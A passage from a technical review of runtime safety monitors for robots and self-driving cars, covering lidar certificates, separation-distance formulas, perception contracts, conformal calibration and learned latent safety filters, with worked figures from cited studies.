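The monitor misses anything that fits through the permitted gaps between scan points. An earlier version of *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives figures for one setting. With that setting, the monitor rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour. At that speed, the certificate can rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. Permitting only smaller gaps would require more points and a longer check. The scanner also has only 16 rows, so a thin horizontal bar such as a parking barrier can fall between two of them.

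In this design, a false alarm will also occur if a bug stops the controller from assembling a good certificate, because the monitor will intervene even though the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this is harder to defend where stopping is dangerous.

### A certificate for lane lines

A lidar reading is direct evidence of empty space, but a pixel shows very little without context. The team's certificate for lane lines therefore includes more interpretation. It contains the camera image, two curves that describe the lane lines as seen from above, a matrix that converts between that view and the camera's, and brightness thresholds for processing the image. The monitor then works through four steps:

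1. It checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US freeway.
2. It processes the image to pick out edges and bright areas.
3. It converts each curve to the camera's view and builds a thin template in the same shape.
4. It slides the template across the processed image. The best match must lie on the proposed line and be strong enough to pass a set threshold.

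The team ran this check on recorded drives by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The monitor caught wrong lane lines in "several instances", though openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds each time. It also rejected the lane lines inferred from a dashcam image of a Tesla that nearly hit a concrete barrier. The near miss presumably happened because the car's software mistook a band of light on the barrier for a lane line. In the racecar tests, the team put down misplaced strips of tape, and the monitor rejected every bad lane line that resulted.

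It also raised false alarms when cars queuing at a traffic light hid the lines and when a line had faded. Chow and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so we can't tell whether a driver would tolerate it. They suggest that self-driving cars may need better-painted roads. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than 5 metres. They concede that this is too slow for production but expect optimisation to fix it.

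A reflection on a barrier could pass both tests if it looked like a lane line. The team therefore added a version that also requires lidar points along each line to lie on the ground. When they raised one strip of tape on a platform, the two lines still looked plausible in the camera image, but the monitor rejected them. However, this version relies on the controller to work out where the ground is, and the monitor cannot check the answer, so the trusted base again includes a complicated piece of perception.

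In one lane experiment, a simulated camera signed and timestamped dashcam images, and the monitor accepted only images less than 0.8 seconds old and newer than any it had already received. The team wrote four malicious controllers, which proposed false lane lines, altered the images or timestamps, sent old images, or sent nothing. The monitor detected all four. But signing doesn't help when the scene itself is misleading, because the camera would also sign an image of a false line on the road.

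### Range sensors that can stop the robot

Factories use a simpler form of the same idea. A dedicated sensor measures the distance to the nearest object, and the safety system slows or stops the robot regardless of the main controller's output. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a version in which laser scanners tracked people "or any moving objects" and the system sent stop and restart commands based on a minimum distance.

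The usual formula for that distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the formula is now a binding part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025. The protective separation distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

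Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the terms. Take a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, needs 0.1 seconds to react and then slows evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person can walk before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
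| S_r | How far the robot moves before it begins to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.5 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.21 m |

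The 1.6 metres per second is a default walking speed for systems that don't measure the person's speed. If the person comes closer than 1.21 metres, the robot has to start braking.

Z_d is the term in the formula that depends on the quality of the sensing. For lidar, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* attributes this uncertainty to scan alignment errors, the grid into which the software sorts the points, and the scanner's limited resolution. If Z_d rises from 0.10 to 0.30 metres and nothing else changes, S becomes 1.41 metres. The circle that must stay clear around the robot grows by 36%, from 4.6 to 6.2 square metres, so the robot stops more often, though the person is no less safe.

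The person's own walking accounts for more than half of the 1.21 metres, so a fast response can save more space than an accurate sensor. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the example of a robot with a top speed of 5 metres per second that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100 milliseconds. It calculates a distance of only 0.236 metres, before adding C and Z_d. That figure looks optimistic because it allows just 5 cm for braking, whereas a robot that slowed evenly from top speed over 100 milliseconds would travel 25 cm. Allowing 25 cm for braking raises the distance to 0.436 metres.

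Sensors for this job carry a safety rating, such as Safety Integrity Level 2 (SIL 2) or Performance Level d (PL d), which grades how reliably a safety function works. A recent example is the ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair. According to Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*, Sonair puts the probability of a dangerous failure below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 6.7 million hours. Many mobile robots rely on laser scanners that cover a single plane and miss anything above or below it. Sonair's *Robotersicherheit wird dreidimensional* (2026) gives the new sensor's field of view as 180 by 180 degrees. In the same release, Sonair's chief executive says the sensor independently verifies that the space around the robot is safe, without relying on cameras, AI systems or motion control.

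Mantis Robotics (2026) builds the range sensing into the arm. The company says its MR-1 arm, which can move at up to 10 metres per second, slows when the sensors detect a moving object nearby. It also says all of the arm's safety functions have PL d certification.

### What a distance leaves out

Range data shows that something is near but gives little information about what it is. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that common safety sensors can hardly distinguish people from objects, so a robot slows for a passing delivery cart as it would for a worker. Jackson and colleagues' lidar monitor has the same limitation, because a paper bag can block the same beams as a falling rock.

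A separation distance can protect a person who walks up to the table, but not the things on it, because the arm has to work among them. Suppose the arm carries a full cup over the laptop. A range sensor would register a small cylinder above a flat object, and would register much the same if the cup were empty. It also wouldn't show that the flat object is a laptop that liquid would ruin.

A certificate could include a signed camera image of the cup. The monitor would then need a short, verifiable program that decides from the image whether the cup is full and what is underneath it. Nobody has such a program for arbitrary kitchens. Jackson and colleagues accept that their approach may fail where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Certified control suits the case of clear space in front of a car because the monitor can check for it with a little geometry.

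They also assume that a logical argument can justify how the main controller works. A vision-language-action model may not produce lane lines, a list of obstacles or anything else to put in a certificate. An engineer could add a separate program to assemble the evidence, but for a spill, that program would have the same problem with the cup.

### Learned detection on rated hardware

Many developers now want the safety system to at least recognise people. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured how this affects the separation distance. They used four neural networks to locate a person with a colour-and-depth camera while a robot arm tightened screws on an engine block. The arm slowed instead of stopping when the person came close, so they left out S_s, the term for stopping distance.

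| Sensing method | Longest delay | Resulting S_h | Depth error used for Z_d | Mean time for the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the body | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Positions of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | – | 27.0 s |

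The network with the smallest depth error was also the slowest, and its delay alone added 1.30 metres. The robot still finished about 16% sooner with this network than with a laser scanner. Bricher and Müller attribute the difference to the large allowance for C that scanners require. They tested one person doing one task, and they describe the system as a feasibility study, not a certified product.

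Their error figures combine average errors with standard deviations, so individual errors can be larger. More seriously, the recognition method failed to detect the person at all in some poses. A larger Z_d cannot correct for this, because the formula requires the distance to a detected person.

Vendors announced products of this kind in 2026. Algorized (2026) says its learned model, running with a KUKA robot arm, can tell a human from a robot or an "asset" and detect a motionless worker by breathing and heart rate. The model uses a radar sensor from Texas Instruments that Algorized describes as SIL2-certified. The announcement gives no safety rating for the model itself.

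NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer for robots, combines AI processing with a "safety island", a physically isolated section with its own power and clocks. NVIDIA says that Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the computer into its system for detecting people. NVIDIA's sensor link also authenticates each device and encrypts its data, much as certified control requires signed readings. These features protect against faulty hardware and tampering, but a network can still overlook a person when the hardware works and the images are genuine.

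How much that matters depends on what the learned model is allowed to change. Suppose a range sensor always stops the robot at 1.21 metres, and a network can only slow the robot earlier. The network's mistakes waste time, but the range sensor still protects the person. If the network can also shorten that distance for objects it classifies as machines, a mistake can put a person at risk. Algorized advertises this second kind of benefit when it says that telling humans from assets keeps the rest of the work area productive.

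Himmelsbach and colleagues likewise propose a shorter distance for machines than for people, on the grounds that hitting a machine causes only financial loss. They would use thermal cameras to recognise people, and in their tests these detected a person up to 4 metres away. But they found that clothing, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal, so a robot could apply the shorter distance to a worker in full protective gear.

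## The view that learned perception is acceptable once its error is bounded

No short program can decide from an image whether a cup is full or whether the object under it is a laptop, so certified control can't prevent a spill. Some engineers would let a learned recogniser supply such facts, as long as the interface between recogniser and verifier specifies how wrong they can be. The verifier can then allow for the error, much as the separation formula allows for uncertainty about a person's position. This approach requires engineers to establish how much error the rest of the system can tolerate and how much the recogniser makes.

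### Perception contracts

In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) start from a controller that provably keeps an invariant when perception is perfect, and ask which wrong estimates would be harmless. An estimate is harmless for a given true state if the controller, acting on that estimate, still keeps the invariant in every situation that shares that state. A perception contract is a formula over pairs of true state and estimate that is satisfied only when the estimate is harmless for that state.

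Suppose, for example, that the arm at the table can push the laptop at most 1 cm between readings, and that it stops when the estimated displacement exceeds 3 cm. If the laptop has really moved 2 cm, any estimate is harmless, because the next push takes it to 3 cm at most. If it has really moved 4.5 cm, the arm has to stop, so the estimate must be above 3 cm. This gives the contract

true displacement ≤ 4 cm, or estimate > 3 cm

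An estimate that is 2 cm too low is harmless at a true displacement of 3.5 cm but not at 4.5 cm. A single error limit for all states would have to be about 1 cm, which is needlessly strict most of the time. Similarly, a car can tolerate a larger error in the middle of its lane than at the edge.

Astorga and colleagues prove that the system is safe if the recogniser meets the contract in every state the system can reach, and if their model of the environment covers everything the real environment can do. A solver can check that a contract protects the invariant, but whether a network meets the contract has to be tested, because perception still has no exact specification.

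### Learning a contract from images

The team doubts that people could write such contracts by hand, so its software learns them:

1. The team collects images with known true states and runs the network on each, which gives pairs of true state and estimate.
2. A solver labels each pair as harmless or harmful.
3. A learner builds a decision tree that classifies all the pairs correctly.
4. The solver searches for a harmful pair that the tree would accept. If it finds one, the pair joins the examples and the learner tries again. If it finds none, the tree becomes the contract.

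One contract covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and pointing towards it. In one branch of the tree, the contract accepts an estimate if the heading error in one direction is below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees.

The team tested the method in simulation on a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a robot that drives between rows of crops. They divided the possible positions and headings into regions and learned a separate contract for each. In the table below, a region is "safe" if every training image in it led to a harmless estimate.

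| | Lane-tracking vehicle | Crop-row robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 24,144 | 7,733 |
| Safe regions | 30 of 40 | 14 of 25 |
| Safe regions for which the software found a contract | 26 to 30, depending on the set-up | 14 |
| New pairs classified correctly, safe regions | 99.9% | 100% |
| New pairs classified correctly, other regions | 80–89% | 83–99% |

The vehicle's figures depend on a change to the invariant. The original version required the car to keep getting closer to the centre line and better aligned with it. When the car was almost centred, a tiny error could place it on the wrong side of the line, and it would steer slightly the wrong way, which broke the invariant harmlessly. Only 22 regions were safe under that version, so the team dropped the requirement for cars that were already close to the line and well aligned. Some of the ten regions that remained unsafe were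 truly dangerous. When the car was near the edge of the lane and facing outward, the network often failed and the controller drove the car off the road.

The 99.9% is how often the contract classified a pair correctly. It is not a safety rate, because it doesn't measure how often the network met the contract. In some cases the solver produced only false counterexamples, and the team accepted the contract without a complete proof.

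An earlier method, from Hsieh, Li and colleagues' *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, represents the tolerable errors with simpler shapes. In Astorga and colleagues' comparison, it took about 5 seconds per region, compared with more than 90 for the contracts. It covered 95% of the harmless training pairs in safe regions, while the contracts covered practically all.

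A robot can't check a perception contract directly during operation, because the contract refers to the true state and the robot has only an estimate. In their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) therefore consider contracts more useful before deployment than during it. One research group has worked around this problem by computing which true states could have produced a given estimate. Contracts can also help define the conditions in which a system may operate. In work on automated landing, researchers started with a wide range of lighting conditions and narrowed it until they found light levels and sun angles for which a safe contract existed.

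### From a confusion matrix to a risk

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how likely a recogniser's errors are to cause an accident. It studies an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

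The team sorted distances into five bands and headings into three, then ran the network on 11,108 images with known true values. A confusion matrix records how often each true band led to each estimate. For heading, it looks like this:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

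Overall, the network chose the right band for 70% of headings and 62% of distances. To see the effect of these errors, the team put the percentages into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and chance. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the matrix row for the true state. The controller chooses a turn based on the estimate, and a simple model of the plane's motion gives the new true state. The program PRISM then adds up the probability of every path that ends in a violation.

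The first two moves are simple enough to work out by hand from the published figures. The plane starts on the line, heading straight. There is a 27% chance that the estimates make the controller turn right, usually because the network has reported a left heading. The plane is then to the right of the line and heading right, where the chance of another right turn is 3.7%. The model counts that second turn as turning too far, so the risk from this path is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. Turning too far to the left adds almost nothing. A model this coarse is better for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

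The team used it to test a runtime guard that discards an image when activity inside the network matches patterns that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The system then takes another image, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot. About 82% of the images passed. With the rest discarded, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for distance, and the calculated risk of a violation fell.

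In the model, every new image has the same 18% chance of failing the guard, so three failures in a row should occur only 0.6% of the time. On a real taxiway, low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so the system would probably abort more often than the model predicts.

The calculation also assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, replies that a system should be safe at least in the average case. She also describes a worst-case method that assumes nothing about perception, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the test images. Software works out which sequences of estimates would keep the plane safe, and a monitor puts the plane into a safe state if the network's output departs from them. The guarantee still depends on the model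 of the plane's motion, and an inaccurate network could make the plane stop often.

### Conformal calibration

At the table, the verifier needs a bound on how far the recogniser's displacement reading could be from the true value. Conformal calibration provides this bound using only measurements, and it works for any recogniser.

Suppose somebody sets up 99 scenes that the recogniser has never seen, measures the laptop's displacement in each with a ruler, and notes the size of the recogniser's error. For a margin that holds at rate 1 − α, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the standard formula for which error to use. With N errors sorted from smallest to largest, it is number

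⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

where the brackets mean rounding up. Say the 95th smallest error is 3.1 cm. The verifier adds 3.1 cm to every reading before it applies the 5 cm limit, so only readings up to 1.9 cm pass. The earlier reading of 3.2 cm no longer does, because the true displacement could be as much as 6.3 cm.

The formula works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, so that their order carries no information about the errors. Wan and colleagues point out that training a policy against the verifier breaks this condition.

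A 95% margin puts no limit on how large the remaining 5% of errors can be. If the recogniser mistook a tray for the laptop in two of the 99 scenes and was off by 40 cm, the margin could still be 3.1 cm. A 99.9% margin would be stricter, but it requires at least 999 measured scenes.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 scenes that somebody might have collected. About one set in 40 would give a margin that covers fewer than 90% of later readings.

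Finally, the rate is an average over easy and hard scenes. The margin might hold 99% of the time when the laptop is in full view and far less often when plates hide half of it. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that follow a leader by camera. A single margin was too cautious when the leader was in clear view and too small when it was near the edge of the image or the limit of the camera's range. The method calibrates a separate margin for each region and blends them smoothly. In simulation, the robots stayed safe much more often than with a single margin. The same approach could give the laptop a small margin when it is in full view and a large one when it is half hidden. If the large margin exceeded 5 cm, no reading would pass until the laptop came back into view.

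### Why accuracy per frame misleads

A rule such as "always" applies to a whole run, but developers often report a recogniser's accuracy per frame. Suppose the recogniser misses the vase in 2% of frames. A 30-second run at 20 frames a second has 600 frames, so the recogniser will miss the vase in about 12 of them.

A persistence window of a few frames removes isolated misses, as it does flickering contact readings. But the 12 misses could also occur in a row as the arm passes in front of the vase, leaving a gap of 0.6 seconds in which an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 30 cm. A recogniser that works perfectly except for one ten-second gap in every 500 seconds also has a 2% miss rate. A window long enough to cover that gap would leave the verifier using an old position for ten seconds.

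Anyone reporting the miss rate therefore also needs to report how long the gaps last, especially when the arm is near the vase. Many of the methods that Mitra and colleagues survey treat each frame separately, and Astorga and colleagues leave sequences of images to future work.

Conformal calibration can avoid the problem by treating each run as one data point. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems* scores a run by its worst moment. If k of N calibration runs are unsafe, the chance that the next run is unsafe is at most (k + 1) / (N + 1). This bound is 5% with 4 unsafe runs out of 99, and 1% with none. It holds even when misses come in groups, because a long series of misses that leads to an accident counts as one unsafe run. However, someone has to know what really happened in every calibration run, and the bound applies only to the policy that produced those runs.

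### Margins for a robot in motion

A runtime check also has to look ahead so that it can warn before the robot breaks a rule. Wan and colleagues describe a method in which engineers calibrate the errors of a model that predicts future states, which gives the monitor a range for the satisfaction margin several steps ahead.

Consecutive moments in a run resemble each other, which breaks exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference deals with this by updating the margin as the robot works. It keeps a working error rate α and changes it after each step:

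new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each success raises α by 0.05 points, which narrows it. These changes cancel out when one step in 20 is a miss.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses adaptive conformal inference to adjust when a learned safety filter takes over from the normal policy. *CoCoNav* (2026) also updates its error bounds online for a robot that moves through crowds. The robot checks its planned motion and a contingency motion against the current bounds and brakes if neither passes.

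The guarantee in *CoCoNav* limits how often the robot gets too close to people over the long run, so several violations could still occur in the first minute. Adaptive methods also need the actual outcome soon after each prediction. A robot in a crowd can see where a person went, but the verifier at the table may never receive data on how far a hidden laptop moved.

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, tested a simpler allowance on a real robot arm. Their safeguard samples nearby arm positions, checks each for collisions in a virtual copy of the scene, and scales back the policy's movements to keep the arm in a region that is probably collision-free. With an obstacle on its usual path, the arm hit something in all 25 runs without the safeguard and in none of 25 with it, while task success fell from 52% to 44%. The team then used a camera to estimate the obstacle's position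 and enlarged the virtual obstacle by 2 mm, their calculated camera calibration error. The arm completed 20 more runs without a collision.

Twenty runs without a collision are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The 2 mm allowance covers small errors in an obstacle's estimated position, but not obstacles that the camera misses. Beaudin and colleagues leave spills and moving people to future work.

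### Scenes unlike the calibration data

The 3.1 cm margin applies to scenes like the 99 used to calculate it. It may be far too small for a laptop with a mirrored lid or a table in low evening sun. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in its conformal guarantees, which may fail when the robot's actions change how nearby people behave.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2025) argues in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where new kinds of objects and events keep appearing. A controller can be cautious at the right moments only if perception reports its own uncertainty correctly. Engineers know how to do this for familiar scenes. For an unfamiliar scene, the system first has to detect that it is unfamiliar, which works only if the network represents new things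 differently from known ones, and nobody can guarantee that it does. A network that was never trained on folding tablets may represent one just like a placemat, and the verifier would then receive a high-confidence report that the table holds nothing fragile.

Research on novelty detection supports him. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) states that, under general assumptions, no algorithm can be guaranteed to detect objects from unknown categories. Detectors have improved greatly since then, but Dietterich (2025) still states in conference slides that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

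One reply is to prove only that a robot is safe if certain assumptions hold, then list those assumptions and work to reduce them. Dietterich himself favours this approach. It suits a factory cell, where the operator controls the lighting and which objects are present, better than a home, where anyone can put something new on the table.

Another reply is that the robot should detect unfamiliar scenes as well as it can and stop. Pasareanu suggests using such detectors as runtime guards, and *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* proposes switching to a more conservative filter whenever the robot's inferences look unreliable. This should prevent many accidents, but it does not restore the guarantee, because engineers can't calibrate how often a detector misses an unfamiliar scene. They have plenty of familiar scenes for calibrating how often it stops the robot in those, but no representative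 sample of scenes nobody has anticipated. Stopping also helps only when the robot can stop safely.

Dietterich's own answer is to count anomalies and near misses after deployment, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone, and to redesign the system in response. At the table, a near miss might be a reading of 1 cm when the laptop has moved 4.5 cm. The laptop is still within the 5 cm limit, but the 3.5 cm error exceeds the margin. One such case in 20 is normal for a 95% margin, but several in a week of otherwise accurate readings would be a reason to measure 99 new scenes. Retraining the recogniser would be another reason, because the old errors came from a network that is no longer in use.

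## The view that the safety judgement itself has to be learned

An error bound is useful only if someone can say what the correct reading would have been. A ruler can give the correct reading for the laptop's displacement, but many household hazards have no such measurement. Suppose the robot leaves a pan of hot oil within a child's reach. A rule could require the handle to be 40 cm from the edge of the counter, but the danger also depends on the child's height, whether there is a stool nearby and how hot the oil still is. An engineer could add a predicate for each of these, but the next kitchen would need different ones. Similarly, a rule against touching a clean bowl with a gripper that has touched raw chicken does not cover contamination from juice that drips off a plate into the salad.

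Some researchers conclude that a learned model has to make the safety judgement as well as supply the facts. Their main argument is that predicates discard information too early. Once software has reduced a scene to "the gripper holds the bag" and "the bag is above the table", no rule can recover how the bag is sagging, even though the camera image shows that its contents are about to fall out. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues add that every new concept, such as "dropping" as well as "holding", may need another learned module with its own errors. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) quotes roboticists who raised the difficulty in 2009, when discussing how to build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine: "they are in English – how the heck do you program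 that?"

### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a runtime check for a hazard of this kind, a robot arm that spills sweets from an open bag. The cameras can't show where the sweets are inside the bag. Even with that information, it would be extremely hard to write down which arrangements of sweets, bag and gripper lead to a spill. But a spill is easy to recognise in an image once it has happened, and the method starts from there:

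1. The team records the robot at work, including some failures, and trains a world model on the recordings. One network, the encoder, compresses the camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. People label the recorded images as safe or failed. From these labels, a classifier learns a score ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure.
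3. A third network learns a value V(z), which measures how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means that it can no longer avoid failure.
4. At runtime, the filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would produce and computes its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a safety policy, learned together with V, takes over.

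The value satisfies the equation

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. Suppose the arm has just jerked the closed end of the bag upwards and nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ(z) is +0.8. If stopping leads to a state with value −0.2, lowering the bag to −0.3 and continuing to −0.9, the best available value is −0.2. V(z) is therefore −0.2, and a spill is already unavoidable although the classifier still reports a safe scene.

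Engineers have long done this calculation, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, with known equations of motion and handwritten failure conditions. Solving it exactly isn't feasible for a latent state with hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. This training uses only the world model's predictions, so it requires no real spills beyond those already recorded.

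In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so an ordinary collision rule would have been too strict. In one run, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't register a failure until step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. A rival method that estimates the risk of a future violation did worse, failing in 22% of runs and leaving 70% unfinished even with a strict risk threshold.

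For the real arm, the team recorded 1,300 runs with a bag of Skittles, 150 of which ended in a spill. They deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few runs the true spill rate with the filter could be from about 8% to 55%. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

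The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The team suspects that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar but that the world model had never learned how they move.

### Unfamiliar states

A gap in the training data can make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model on recordings without right turns, the filter classed a state as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. A gap can also make a filter too permissive, which is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without data from inside a forbidden region. When a simulated car drove into that region, the model predicted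 that the car would jump to a safe place.

Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree. If the disagreement u exceeds a limit ε, the filter counts the step as a failure, even if the predicted scene looks safe. The score becomes

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar states as well as known failures. The team tested this in 1,000 simulated runs in which an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three:

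| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With the disagreement limit | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Failures fell by ten points, but unfinished runs rose by most of that amount, and the filter intervened about five times as often. The team sets ε by conformal calibration on familiar data, which limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar situations that go undetected. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong even when all the networks agree on it.

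*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the robot's experience during operation to estimate how far off its current prediction might be. It compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, then acts on the lowest safety value within the estimated range. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) identifies a related weakness in most such filters, which rely on a single expected future and are therefore fragile when the same action can have several results.

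### Unsafe regions set by a picture

A basic latent filter covers one kind of failure, and covering a new kind requires new labels and training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a user show the robot an image of an unwanted outcome. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one, so the value network learns to avoid the outcome in whatever image it receives. At runtime, the filter intervenes if it predicts that the scene would become too similar to the user's image.

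Agrawal and colleagues found that a safety filter needed separate training to judge what counts as too close. In a simulated driving test, a filter that compared raw latent states judged 48% of unsafe states to be safe. After the team trained a small extra network so that similarity between latent states would reflect the distance between the car's positions, the figure fell to 8%. When a real robot arm swept sweets across a table, objects came closer to the forbidden region than the set distance less than 2% of the time. A single filter could also protect a region between two others, which a set of three fixed filters failed to do. The method accepts only images like those in the world model's training data.

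*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a safety filter that takes its constraint from language. In block-stacking tests, the robot usually kept to the required order but often couldn't finish the stack, mostly because the filter had moved the gripper to where it could no longer grasp the next block.

### Embedding Temporal Logic

Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues propose a compromise called Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL). A fixed program still applies the temporal rules, such as "always" and "until", but learned image representations replace the handwritten predicates. A pretrained network turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar scenes should lie close together. An engineer defines a predicate by supplying reference images, a distance measure d and a threshold ε. The usual form is

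min over reference images g of d(z, g) ≤ ε

where z is the embedding of the current image. The predicate is true if the scene is close enough to at least one reference image. An engineer can reverse the inequality or replace the minimum with a maximum.

In one example, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin, ε minus the distance, falls from 0.082 to about −0.02, so the rule "always not grasped" fails on the fourth frame, when the gripper closes on the object. The margin is calculated the same way as in the laptop example, but these distances have no physical unit.

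The team chose thresholds from labelled recordings and measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a check detects with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1. In a simulated driving task, ETL scored 0.85 for detecting when the car reached a goal and 0.80 for detecting when it entered the zone around an obstacle. It detected 94% of the frames in which the car was in that zone, but 31% of its detections were false. A conformal threshold, meant to reduce missed detections, raised the detection rate for the goal from 83% to 93% but lowered the rate for the obstacle from 94% to 92%.

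Manipulation tasks gave mixed results:

| Task | ETL | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, simulated | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks, simulated | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Pick and place, simulated | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Five recordings of real robots | 0.813 | 0.390 |

ETL's large lead on real recordings is less impressive than it looks. It was compared with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, and the predicates described phases of a task, such as holding and releasing an object, rather than hazards. ETL also got the order of the phases wrong in one of the five recordings, where different phases had similar embeddings. A full cup and an empty one may be just as hard to tell apart if nothing in the network's training depended on the difference.

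### Vision-language models as judges of danger

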